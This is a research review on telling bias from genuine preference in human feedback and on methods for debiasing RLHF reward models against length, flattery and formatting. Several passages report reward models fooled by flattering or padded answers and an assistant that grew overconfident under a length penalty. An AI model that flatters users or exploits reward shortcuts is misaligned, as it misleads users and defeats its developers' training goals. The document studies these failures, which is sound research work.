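In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement on Twitter (now X) with what users said they wanted to see. Twitter ordered its main timeline by predicting whether a user would engage with each tweet, for instance by replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets this algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then viewed both sets mixed together in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

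Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based timeline. But users rated its tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread), which suggests that time spent is a poor guide to what people want. Political tweets that the algorithm chose scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological timeline. This difference is modest. If ratings followed a bell curve, a political tweet from the algorithm would still be rated higher than one from the chronological timeline about 45% of the time.

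The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility between political camps, by 0.24. By Martin's reasoning, the gap in the political ratings would point to a bias in engagement, with people drawn into quarrels they would rather not see. But that conclusion assumes that the survey answers are a more reliable guide to people's preferences than their engagement is.

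Milli and colleagues explored what would happen if a platform did rely on them. They built each person a new timeline from the ten tweets that person had rated highest out of about 20, breaking ties at random. The new timelines were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other political side, and nearly all of the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

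Neither people's approval nor their actions can show whether the wish to read attacks on one's opponents is a bias or a preference. It also isn't clear that approval is generally less partial than action. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by engagement showed people more content from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. A developer who always trusted approval over action would therefore reduce one kind of favouritism and might increase another. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly on reflection, not only by reflex.

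They also tried a version that broke ties against tweets that expressed hostility to the other camp. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. It worked by adding the researchers' judgement that hostility should count against a tweet. That judgement was in neither channel, and it is a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense. They needed to add only one rule, which applied to every timeline.

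The study tests Martin's proposal less directly than an ideal test would, because it compared people's wishes with an algorithm's predictions of engagement rather than with what each participant did on seeing each tweet. Poor predictions may therefore account for some of the gap. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than the Twitter users in a national survey, and rating 20 tweets in a row may have tired them. The new timelines were also drawn from a very small pool of tweets. The algorithm had selected about half of them because it predicted engagement, and people who would have welcomed civil tweets from the other side may have found none to choose.

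### One label for every comparison

Asking people for their approval adds a second kind of answer, but it is easier to collect the same kind of answer under different conditions. Economists call a condition, such as the order of the options or which one is the default, a frame if it can affect what people choose but not which option they prefer. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, work out what can be learned from two frames when each person chooses only once.

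In an invented example of position bias, raters compare responses A and B, shown in random order. Of those who see A first, 70% choose it, compared with 40% of those who see it second. If position only ever pushes raters towards the first response, there are three types of rater: those who choose A in either position, those who choose B in either position, and those who choose whichever comes first. Only the first type chooses A when it comes second, so they make up 40% of raters. Only the second type chooses B when A comes first, so they make up 30%. The remaining 30% choose whichever response comes first.

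So 70% of raters choose consistently, and 40 out of every 70 of these, or about 57%, prefer A. In general, if s₁ is the share who choose A when it is first and s₂ the share who choose it when it is second, then

share of consistent raters who prefer A = s₂ / (s₂ + 1 − s₁)

Developers who know about position bias often show each order half the time and pool the results. With these figures, they would find that 55% choose A. Pooling removes the advantage of coming first, but the raters who follow the order split evenly between A and B, so the more of them there are, the closer the result is to a tie. If the two figures were 90% and 30%, pooling would give 60%, although 75% of the consistent raters would prefer A. Goldin and Reck note the same effect in a referendum with two randomly assigned wordings, where the pull towards an even split could defeat a proposal that needs a supermajority.

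Four assumptions made this calculation possible:

- The order of the responses has no bearing on which one a rater prefers.
- The order that a rater sees is unrelated to how that rater would choose.
- Everyone whom the order affects is pulled in the same direction.
- Raters who would choose the same response in either order prefer that response.

An experimenter can guarantee the second by randomising. The third concerns behaviour, so showing some raters both orders would test it, although their first answer may influence their second. The first and fourth concern what people want, and people's choices cannot establish them, however many are collected.

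The first is a label on a whole kind of effect. "Order is irrelevant" covers every comparison in the dataset, whatever the responses are about, so nobody had to mark individual judgements. The label doesn't specify how many people the order sways, so that information came from the choices. The label is safe to use when the order is random, but the order of search results is evidence of their quality, so a sensible person may take it into account.

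The third assumption narrows the possible range of support for A more than its modest wording suggests. Suppose that 60% of raters choose whatever comes first, 30% choose whatever comes second, and 10% always choose A. These raters would also choose A 70% of the time when it is first and 40% of the time when it is second. The 90% whose choice depends on the order might all prefer B or all prefer A, so support for A could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. With the assumption, support for A among all raters must lie between 40% and 70%.

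Shared biases can violate the fourth assumption. If A is the padded response, some of the 40% who choose it in either position are choosing it for its length, and varying the position can't reveal that. In Goldin and Reck's example, some people accept whichever payment is the default, and others ignore the default but are impatient. An impatient person will take a smaller, earlier payment under either default, so a researcher using the method will wrongly conclude that they prefer it. To find the impatience, the researcher would also have to vary how soon the payments arrive, and would have to decide that impatience is an error. A label about order therefore removes only the effect of order.

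### The people who follow the frame

The 57% figure describes only the raters who choose consistently. The rest would choose the first response regardless of which one they preferred, so their choices don't show what they want. If the same share of them prefer A, then 57% of all raters do, but that is a further assumption, and Goldin and Reck expect it to fail in many settings.

They test it on pension data from a large American health-care and insurance company. Until April 1998 new employees had to sign up if they wanted to join the company's pension plan, and 49.1% did. After that the company enrolled them unless they opted out, and 85.9% took part. The same formula implies that 63.2% of employees would have made the same decision under either policy, and that 77.7% of these consistent employees preferred to enrol. Demographic groups with a larger share of consistent employees also showed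 a stronger preference for enrolling, which suggests that the employees who followed the default were less keen on the pension than the consistent ones.

Employees who followed the default were less keen to enrol than the others, but the estimated size of the gap depends on why they followed it. If they have the same preferences as other employees of the same pay, age, sex and race, about 71% of them preferred to enrol, compared with 75% of all employees. If people follow a default when the decision matters little to them, the figures are about 56% and 69%. Choosing between these estimates depends on a theory of why people follow defaults, which is an assumption about their planner.

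Researchers can narrow the range by varying something that affects how well people decide but not what they want. Goldin and Reck suggest varying the time pressure, or making some people hold a ten-digit number in memory while they choose. Suppose some raters in the position example get more time, and now choose A 55% of the time when it is first and 45% when it is second. By the same reasoning as before, 45% always choose A, 45% always choose B and 10% still follow the order. The extra time has made another 20% of raters consistent, and only a quarter of them prefer A. Support for A among all raters now lies between 45% and 55%, so the earlier extrapolation to 57% was too high.

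This gain again required no labelled judgements, but it relied on a new assumption that extra time improves people's choices without changing their preferences. That seems reasonable for the effects of position. It is less obvious for a joke, which may be funnier on a quick reading than after a minute's thought.

### When more framed choices do not help

*Informational Requirements of Nudging* (Benkert and Netzer, 2015) shows that a learner who watches one person choose under every possible frame can find out what that person wants, but only for some ways of deciding. A nudge changes a frame with the aim of improving people's choices without restricting them, and nobody can design one without knowing what would count as an improvement. The paper simplifies the task by assuming that the learner already knows the person's decision process, including its errors, and has to find out only the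 preferences.

They compare two processes that look similar from outside. In each, a person chooses among options a, b, c and d, and secretly ranks them c, a, b, d.

One person goes through a list and takes the first option that is good enough, meaning either of their two favourites, a and c. They like c more, but they take a from an alphabetical list and take c only when it comes before a. Because the order always decides between the two, their choices can't show which one they like more, however many lists they are given.

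The other person is using a search engine that shows two options on each of its two pages. They turn to the second page only if nothing on the first is available, and they choose the best available option on whichever page they reach. As options go in and out of stock, their choices reveal how they rank the options within each page. When the learner puts a and b on the first page, the choices show that the person prefers a to b and c to d, which leaves six of the 24 possible rankings. When it puts a and d there, the choices show that they prefer a to d and c to b. In all four rankings that remain, the top two options are a and c, so the best first page for this person contains those two. Showing that page would also reveal which of the two they prefer.

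A rater who accepts the first adequate response and a rater who doesn't read the second one would both produce a position bias. Telling them apart requires information about how they decide, and Benkert and Netzer mention eye-tracking and browsing records as possible sources. Such data would give a learner information about the planner and could replace many labels, but only for people whose way of deciding lets their choices reveal their preferences.

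Benkert and Netzer prove that when a decision process has what they call the frame cancellation property, no amount of data on framed choices can show that one frame serves the person better than another. A large class of processes has this property, including those of people who settle for an option that is good enough and those of people who always accept the default when there are two options. The same is true of raters who always choose the first response. To find out what these raters want, a learner has to add an assumption, change the conditions enough that they stop following the order, or get the information from another source.

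Even where preferences can be learned, a learner may have to observe too many frames for this to be practical. Benkert and Netzer derive an upper limit on the number a learner could need, which corresponds to the number of possible rankings of the options. There are 24 rankings for four options and more than 3.6 million for ten. Learning the search-engine user's preferences takes at most three frames, but some other processes require as many as the upper limit.

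### Informed choosers as a benchmark

One way to separate bias from preference is to look at what better-informed people choose. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) applied this idea to branded goods. In 2013 an American pharmacy chain sold 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin for $6.29 and 100 tablets of its own aspirin, with the same active ingredient and dose, for $1.99. Shoppers who paid the higher price may have valued the brand for its reliability or familiarity, or they may have been mistaken about what they were getting.

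Bronnenberg and colleagues matched households' shopping records from 2004 to 2011 with survey answers about the main shopper's knowledge and occupation. The average shopper chose a national brand of headache remedy over a store brand 26% of the time, compared with 9% for pharmacists. Pharmacists could differ from other shoppers in income or choice of store, so the researchers also compared households of similar income and demographics that bought from the same chain in the same market and quarter. In that comparison, households whose main shopper was a pharmacist or physician were 15 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand.

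If we assume that informed and uninformed shoppers would get the same benefit from each product, this gap measures error, and more than half of ordinary shoppers' purchases of branded headache remedies were mistakes. Using pharmacists as the standard made it possible to estimate the error for a whole category of goods without anyone labelling purchases as biased, but it doesn't show which particular purchases were wrong.

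Some of the evidence supports the assumption. Occupation made little difference to the choices of shoppers who could name all the active ingredients in the survey and believed store brands were just as safe. This suggests that pharmacists' choices reflect their knowledge rather than unusual tastes. Registered nurses also knew far more about the remedies than lawyers, despite having less schooling and lower pay on average, so expertise isn't simply a sign of wealth or education.

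The benchmark doesn't carry over well from one subject to another. Chefs bought store brands of salt, sugar and baking soda 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the average shopper, but health workers were no more likely than others to buy them. Across 50 health-related categories, being a pharmacist or physician cut the probability of buying the national brand by about a quarter on average. Across 241 categories of food and drink, being a chef cut it by only 2%, and in 93 of them chefs leaned towards the national brand. If experts also pay more for branded food, their choices give no reason to call ordinary shoppers' brand loyalty an error. Experts could still share the error, though, and comparing the two groups would not reveal it.

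Bronnenberg and colleagues also warn that correcting people's beliefs about a brand could leave them worse off. Brands are known to have placebo effects, so someone may get more relief from Bayer because they trust it. The word "sweet" raised the same doubt in the chocolate auction.

For human feedback, informed choosers are most useful where experts and everyone else want the same thing. A doctor and a patient both want the correct dose, so the doctor's rejection of an answer with the wrong dose also reflects what the patient wants. The assumption that they want the same thing is much weaker for style, since a doctor may find an explanation padded when a patient needs all of it. Treating the doctor's choice as a trusted label would then replace the patient's bias with the doctor's preference.

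### Changing how people give feedback

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, try to change how people choose so that their choices fit the learner's assumptions, whereas all the methods above only interpret the choices people make. They tested this with a simple driving game on a grid. The vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers taught participants these values and then asked them to compare pairs of short paths. Because participants had been taught the goal, this was a known-goal task, like the simulated mazes but with real people.

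People can sensibly compare two paths by adding up the points scored along each, or by judging how far each fell short of the best possible moves. A path that collects a coin while heading away from the destination may be better by the first rule but worse by the second. Even if people follow one rule perfectly, a learning algorithm that assumes the other will misinterpret their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran three experiments that tried to move people towards each rule. In a follow-up to the second, participants learned the rule in one game and then judged paths in another.

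| What changed | People per group | Moved towards total points? | Moved towards best moves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen showed each path's score under the rule | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Participants learned the rule first | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| They learned it in one game and used it in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| The question had different wording | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

The first experiment was only a proof of concept, because a developer who could display the correct scores would not need feedback. It shows that people use such information when they have it, even without being told to.

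Teaching the rule is more practical. In the original game, teaching either rule clearly moved choices towards it. In the new game, however, participants taught to compare paths with the best possible moves did not choose more in line with that rule, and they reported more trouble focusing and applying their rule than participants taught to add up points. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, but also point out that people without any training already chose largely by comparing paths with the best possible moves, which left less room for improvement.

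Rewording the question is the easiest change to make, but its effects are hard to predict. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people slightly towards adding up points. Asking which one reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect on their choices. In a further follow-up, where the game included tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, neither new question moved people significantly towards the rule it was meant to encourage, and one moved them significantly towards a different rule.

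The researchers also trained reward models on the choices and checked how often the models led to nearly optimal driving. The changes usually helped, sometimes even where the shift in choices was not significant. But teaching people to add up points produced worse reward models than not teaching them, although their choices followed the rule more closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rule. Totals along short paths can leave the underlying values undetermined, so choices that follow the rule can still lack information the reward model needs.

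These experiments are small, and most groups' comparisons came from only nine or ten people. The statistical tests treat each comparison as a separate observation, so the results are less certain than the tests imply. The experiments didn't target a bias such as one toward long or flattering responses. Raters of chat assistants usually judge single responses, where the rules for comparing paths make little difference.

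The approach could still reduce the need for labels in training data by giving the label to the raters instead. Instructing raters to "ignore length unless it adds something useful" gives them the same normative assumption that a learner would get from the label "choosing a response for its length alone is a bias", and one instruction covers every later comparison. Whether raters can follow it has to be tested, and the fatigue in the second game is a reason for doubt. An instruction can also change what people are reporting. In the driving game everybody knew the goal, so a new question could change only how they applied it, but people who judge by their own wants may express a different want when the question changes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which annotators who believed they were shaping a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a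 norm.

They suggest that developers might deliberately ask more than one question. A learner can find out from judgements of total points that a winning lottery ticket is better than a losing one, and from judgements of decision quality that buying the ticket was a mistake. The same person can give both judgements without bias. A learner that followed Martin's proposal and treated every difference between two channels as an error would first have to know that both channels carried answers to the same question.

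## Training experiments on language models with marked biases

Developers can tell raters to ignore padding only before the raters start. Most developers begin with choices that people have already made, so they have to add the information that separates bias from preference when they train the reward model. Researchers have tried four sources of this information: marks on individual judgements, the name of an unwanted feature, counterfactual pairs, and assumptions about where texts and choices come from. With nearly all of these, somebody has to decide that a particular influence is a bias. Length is a good test of such decisions because a longer answer may contain padding or more of what the reader wanted.

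### Marks on individual judgements

Horter and colleagues turn their language model's estimate D, the probability that a bias affected a choice, into a separate rationality parameter for that choice:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. On the larger of their two datasets they use θ = 0.4 and k = 30, so β falls steeply, from 0.998 at D = 0.2 to 0.002 at D = 0.6. They fit the reward model with the usual penalty, −log P, but use each choice's own β to calculate P.

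Lowering β only for marked choices makes them count less relative to the others, whereas lowering it for every choice just stretches the scores, as the padded example showed. Suppose three raters pick the wrong answer to a question and one picks the right answer. With β at 1 for every choice, the fitted gap is about 1.1 in favour of the wrong answer. If the three wrong choices have a D of 0.6 and the right one has a D of 0.2, the gap is about 5.6 in favour of the right answer, because the fit now depends almost entirely on the fourth rater's choice.

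Horter's group constructed the feedback in this experiment, without human raters, from multiple-choice questions that other researchers had written to provoke known biases. One dataset, BRU, has 205 questions on eight biases, and the other, CogBias, supplied about 29,000 cases on 29 biases. They reduced each question to two answers, an unbiased one and one that the bias would produce, and labelled the biased answer as preferred in a fixed share of the training pairs. They trained a reward model on these pairs, used it to train an assistant, Mistral 7B, and had the assistant answer 2,900 new CogBias questions ten times each.

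| Biased to unbiased labels | Correct with β fixed at 1 | Correct with β lowered for marked choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3:1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5:1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training the assistant was right 42.4% of the time, while chance would give 50%. So at 5:1 the method prevented a collapse but left the assistant barely better than chance. On BRU at 3:1 the assistant scored 49.2% with the method, compared with 9–10% with a fixed β, although the test had only 21 questions. Other fixed values of β (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9) did no better than β = 1. The marks had little effect on general truthfulness, since the score on a separate test, TruthfulQA, changed by an insignificant half a point.

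The results depend heavily on the model that does the marking. ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking marked BRU and gave the biased answer the higher D in 98.0% of pairs. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, marked CogBias and did so in 82.2% of pairs after calibration. Compared with a fixed β, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points on the 21 kinds of bias where Mistral was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point on the four kinds where its accuracy was below 55%.

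With a fixed β, the assistant was already right less than 2% of the time, so poor marking could hardly have lowered its accuracy. This weakens the modest reassurance that Horter and colleagues take from finding that poor marking did no harm. Poor marking could do harm in the example with four raters, where marking the one right choice as biased and passing the three wrong ones would widen the gap in favour of the wrong answer from 1.1 to about 7.8.

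The BRU questions have correct answers, so the biases they target are errors. On CogBias, the "right" answer is whichever option the dataset's own measure rates as least biased, so that label is closer to a declaration of what counts as right. Each mark is also unusually informative because the design pairs one biased answer with one unbiased answer. Marking the biased answer therefore also identifies the right one, and the mark works as a trusted label.

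Marking the choice of a padded response as biased would not have this advantage, because it is often impossible to tell from the prompt and responses whether the rater was careless or wanted the detail. Horter's group recognise that reinterpreting people's choices risks paternalism. They defend it by saying that they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. That defence is much harder to make for a preference between two essays of different lengths.

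### Naming a feature

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, need no marks on individual choices. Their method, DIR, trains a reward model to predict raters' choices while keeping the predictions uninformative about a named feature b. For length, b records which of the two responses is longer. The objective is to maximise

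I(prediction; prompt and responses) − λ · I(prediction; b)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one thing supplies on average about another. It is zero only when the two are independent. The weight λ sets how much predictive success the model should give up for independence.

Neither quantity can be calculated exactly. Li's group replace the first with the ordinary Bradley–Terry penalty. For the second, they add a small network that uses the reward model's internal representation of the two responses to predict which one is longer. Training alternates between improving those predictions and changing the reward model so that they fail. Earlier methods penalised the correlation between score and feature, which measures only linear relationships.

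The only outside information is one declaration that length should not matter. A computer can then measure b for every pair in the training data, Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 comparisons. Nobody checked whether the people who chose longer responses would have stood by their choices.

On RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, the correlation between length and score was 0.533 for an ordinary reward model and 0.468 with DIR, the lowest of the methods compared. Length accounted for about 22% of the variation in scores with DIR, down from 28%. The correct correlation is unknown, because some of the longer responses may deserve their higher scores. The source of the ordinary model's tendency to score longer responses higher is also unclear, since the chosen responses in its training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones.

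DIR did not make assistants less capable overall. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 66.2% over nine benchmarks after training with DIR's reward model, compared with 63.3% after training with Skywork's own. The DIR-trained model's answers to a set of hard prompts averaged 679 tokens (word fragments), compared with 754 for the baseline. No people judged the answers, but a larger language model preferred the DIR-trained model's answers to the baseline's 54.3% of the time.

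A cruder correction for length did cause losses. When Li's group subtracted 0.001 from the reward for each unit of length, the same assistant averaged 61.4%. It scored 76.0% on school mathematics problems, compared with 83.9% for the baseline, and 60.4% on a programming test, compared with 70.1%. With a different starting model, the same penalty slightly raised the average. The damage from correcting for length therefore depends on the model and the correction method.

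For other features, Li's group created the bias themselves by adding false labels that favoured bold text in 0.7% of the training pairs and lists in 1.4%. An ordinary reward model then scored the bold version of a response higher 89.0% of the time and the list version higher 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%. One of its four scores on a general test of reward models fell from 98.3 to 93.0, while the other three rose.

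When Li's group left out the false labels, the ordinary model's figures were 49.0% and 52.5%, so about 2% of the data had produced nearly all of the effect. The bias being targeted is therefore a real error in the reward model. But treating 50% as the ideal assumes that readers don't care about lists.

### What a false declaration costs

Li's group say that annotators are instructed to choose more informative responses, which are usually longer. Suppose the longer response is truly the better one in 60% of pairs. A reward model whose choices carry no information about length must pick the longer response in 50% of pairs, so it must be wrong in at least 10% of them. An ordinary reward model that picks the longer response 75% of the time must be wrong in at least 15%. Removing the influence of length therefore lowers the minimum error if the true figure is 60%, but raises it if the true figure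 is 70%, and measuring the lengths of the responses is not enough to determine the true figure.

*Reward Bias Substitution* defines a feature as spurious if the true reward doesn't depend on it once we fix the prompt and the other features on our list. Length may well be spurious if the list includes how much useful detail a response contains, but otherwise it stands in for detail and counts as relevant. Methods that act on length as a whole can't remove padding while keeping useful detail. The paper notes that separating the two requires something more, such as interventions or trusted labels.

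### Counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues take comparisons from the Skywork collection in which neither response shows the unwanted feature, and have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it. The new training pair still marks the original chosen response as better. For length, this trains the reward model not to prefer a worse answer because it has been padded.

These labels are fairly reliable, because the rewritten response was already the worse of the two. But in every added pair, the feature appears only in the rejected response. A reward model can fit these pairs either by ignoring the feature or by penalizing it, and the results suggest that the models sometimes penalized it.

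To measure the effect, Bharadwaj's group had three people judge each of 100 separate counterfactual pairs per feature and used the majority's choice as the standard. Averaged over five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs before the extra training and 32.5% afterwards. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, a difference of three or four pairs in a hundred that could easily be chance. Average scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

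For list structure, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for flattery from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj's group attribute both increases to overcorrection. The reward models had already chosen flattering responses less often than people did, and the new pairs made them choose such responses even less often. If people pick flattering answers that they would reject on reflection, this change may have been an improvement even though it increased disagreement.

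This is the only training method in this section whose target features were compared with people's choices on matched pairs, which is better evidence than simply declaring those features to be biases. But the pairs meant to test length differ in more than length. One published example begins with a one-sentence answer about the benefits of exercise. The lengthened version adds suitable activities, a recommended 30 minutes a day and a reference to the stress hormone cortisol, all in stiff, technical prose. People may prefer it for the advice or reject it for the style, rather than for its length. Ordinary reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of such pairs, but that figure partly measures their response to detail and jargon.

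Researchers who write counterfactual pairs must first think of features to test. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. A language model compares two responses that a reward model has scored and proposes features that could explain the difference in score. Another model adds each feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. He, Wu and colleagues used the passes and failures to train the model that proposes explanations. For one reward model, about 48% of the trained model's explanations passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's.

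From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, the procedure produced six candidate biases:

- padding;
- polished, prestigious wording;
- restating details that the user supplied;
- covering neighbouring topics;
- assertive wording;
- stating uncertainty in numbers.

The edits can show that a feature affects the score, but not that it shouldn't. A language model, GPT-5.5, made that judgment by keeping only the candidate features that seemed unrelated to quality. Some of its decisions are doubtful. In the paper's illustration, a user expects a system's accuracy to be around 70%, varying by about 2 points between runs, and wants to know what performance to expect. The biased answer adds an invented "80–90% confidence" and should score lower than the plain one. But an answer that gave the real 2-point variation would also state uncertainty in numbers, and it would be better than the plain answer,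 which omits the variation.

The researchers then trained three reward models on pairs in which GPT-4o had added one of these features to the rejected response. As a control, they trained the same models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial tricks can fool a reward model.

| Reward model | Before | After ordinary data | After targeted pairs |
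|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork V2 | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced gains 60–71% as large as those from the targeted pairs, so without this control most of the improvement would have looked like a benefit of marking biases. The targeted pairs had a clearer advantage on a second benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B. General judging ability changed little. It rose by 1.7 points for FsfairX and fell by 1.3 for RM-Mistral-7B and 0.4 for Skywork.

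### Structural assumptions

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to prove that a method removes a bias and keeps everything else. They treat each text as the product of hidden factors, which might include its accuracy, tone and length, and prove two theorems about recovering the factors that people should care about.

The first theorem still uses a named feature, S. It assumes that the text and the factors determine each other, and that S has a rich influence, meaning that changing S changes the probability of any event that depends on the factors related to it. Under these assumptions, a learner with enough data can recover all the information in the factors that are independent of S. S can't influence a reward model that receives only this information.

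The first assumption does not strictly hold for text if the factors vary continuously, because there are more possible combinations of continuous values than possible texts. It may still be a reasonable approximation. For length, the definition of an unbiased factor matters more. The method guarantees that S will have no influence, but not that the reward model will keep what people want, because it discards every factor that depends statistically on S. If thorough answers tend to be longer, it discards thoroughness along with length.

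The second theorem relies on differences between raters instead of a named feature. It assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of some of the factors, plus noise, and that texts and weights vary enough to tell the factors apart. Telling the factors apart requires at least as many distinct patterns of weights as there are factors. The learner can then recover the factors that all raters share. These are the unbiased factors only if every rater responds to every unbiased factor and no spurious factor influences every rater.

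That last condition excludes the biases that averaging can't remove. If all raters lean towards longer responses, the method will treat length as part of what people want, and Ng's group say that a spurious factor common to all raters would be indistinguishable from a genuine one. The other condition causes a different problem for text. Some readers want a joke in an explanation and some don't, so humour would drop out of the shared factors even though some readers really do prefer it. The theorem applies best to individual quirks, but with enough raters their effects partly average out anyway.

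The experiments cover only the case with a named feature. On artificial data, the learned factors and the true ones predicted each other well, with an average R² of 0.83 (1 would be perfect). For text, the researchers used BERT, an older and smaller language model, to turn each text into numbers, and GPT-2 to rebuild the text from them. They added a penalty to keep one group of the numbers independent of S.

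In one experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right" tended to accompany correct answers in the training data, and the strength of that link was varied in testing. The lowest accuracy in any test setting was 63% for the method being tested, 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. In another experiment, positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, and the corresponding figures were 60%, 31% and 49%. Both cues were biases by design. The method mostly avoided the false cue, but 60% is modest accuracy for telling positive reviews from negative ones, so the method had learned only a little about the true cue.

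### When one bias replaces another

Removing a bias from a reward model can strengthen a different one in the assistant. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports an experiment with Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers subtracted λ from the reward for every 100 tokens and did four runs each at λ = 0, 4 and 8. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the assistant also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. With λ at 0, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change.

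A small calculation shows how this can happen. In its standard idealised form, training multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score, here exp(score). Suppose that length and confidence follow bell curves among the starting model's responses, with a correlation of −0.5 because caveats make responses longer and less confident. Suppose also that the score gives a weight of 1 to length and 0.5 to confidence, both measured in standard deviations. Training then shifts average confidence by 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. If developers remove the weight on length, the shift becomes 0.5, because the reward for length no longer cancels the effect of the unchanged reward for confidence.

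Testing the reward model on a fixed set of responses would not reveal this, because its weight on confidence is the same before and after. The paper proves more generally that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can separate a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the researcher knows the true reward of every response. Training changes which responses the assistant produces, so the fixed set can miss the ones that would reveal a failure. To detect these failures, researchers can use the corrected reward to train an assistant or select its responses, then measure correctness together with several features, including ones that nobody targeted. The paper classified 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to certify success.

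The experiments above have the same weakness to different degrees. Bharadwaj and colleagues, He and colleagues and Ng and colleagues tested reward models on prepared responses. Li and colleagues went further by training assistants and measuring the length and accuracy of their responses, but those measurements could have missed an increase in flattery or expressed confidence.

Li's group tested correcting a reward model for two biases at once, length and flattery. In the training data, 40% of responses began with "Yes, you are right", and the phrase was more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. Correcting for length alone lowered the correlation between length and score from 0.481 to 0.424, while correcting for both biases lowered it only to 0.445. When the phrase appeared in the worse response, an ordinary reward model picked the better one 82.6% of the time, compared with 88.6%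 after correcting for flattery alone and 84.4% after correcting for both. Each correction partly weakened the other, but the joint version had the best overall accuracy on RM-Bench.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) allows for such interactions when it adjusts individual neurons in a trained reward model to counter five named biases. It considers seven possible numbers of neurons for each bias and searches the 16,807 combinations jointly. The validation data used to choose among them is outside information, in addition to the names of the five biases.

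### Biases that nobody marked

If training on examples with a few biases marked also reduced other biases, developers wouldn't need a complete list. The only result that Horter and colleagues describe as transfer concerns new questions about anchoring, a bias already marked in BRU. After training on BRU, the assistant answered 44.3% of 100 anchoring questions from CogBias correctly, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model. Both figures are below the 50% that guessing would give.

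Their CogBias results contain a more relevant, though unplanned, test. The marking model couldn't recognise four kinds of bias, and its marks for those were close to random, while its marks for most other kinds were good. If learning to avoid the other biases had taught the assistant to reason more carefully in general, it should have improved on these four as well, but it gained at most one point. This was a severe test, because three out of four training labels on those questions favoured the biased answer, and more careful reasoning would have had to overcome those labels.

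The *RewardExplainer* results are more encouraging but hard to interpret. None of the six marked features concerns faulty logic, yet on test cases with broken reasoning the targeted pairs beat ordinary data by 4.3 points for FsfairX and 5.0 for RM-Mistral-7B. They made no difference for Skywork. The percentages are consistent with a category of 140 cases, so those gains would be six and seven cases. On the style category, where the marks on polished and assertive wording should have helped most, the targeted pairs were no better than ordinary data for any of the three reward models. If the marks caused the gains, the gains did not correspond to the features that were marked.

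The pattern is clearer for flattery. Training on ordinary preference data made all three reward models easier to fool with flattering responses, by between 2.4 and 5.2 points. With the targeted pairs, two of them became harder to fool than before training, and the third lost 2.4 points instead of 3.3. The researchers hadn't marked flattery, but they had marked a related habit, restating the user's details and emotional framing. On this evidence, transfer between related biases seems more plausible than transfer to unrelated ones.

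Reward models may gain some protection from bias without any marked examples. Li and colleagues compared DIR with InfoRM, a method that compresses a reward model's internal representation without requiring anyone to specify a bias. Over nine versions of the flattery test, accuracy when the phrase appeared in the worse response averaged 85.7% for an ordinary reward model, 88.3% for InfoRM and 90.0% for DIR. Compression alone therefore achieved about 60% of the improvement that DIR achieved with the feature specified. But the phrase was added artificially and was only loosely connected to quality. Compression may be less likely to discard a feature like length, which may help to predict many of the raters' choices.

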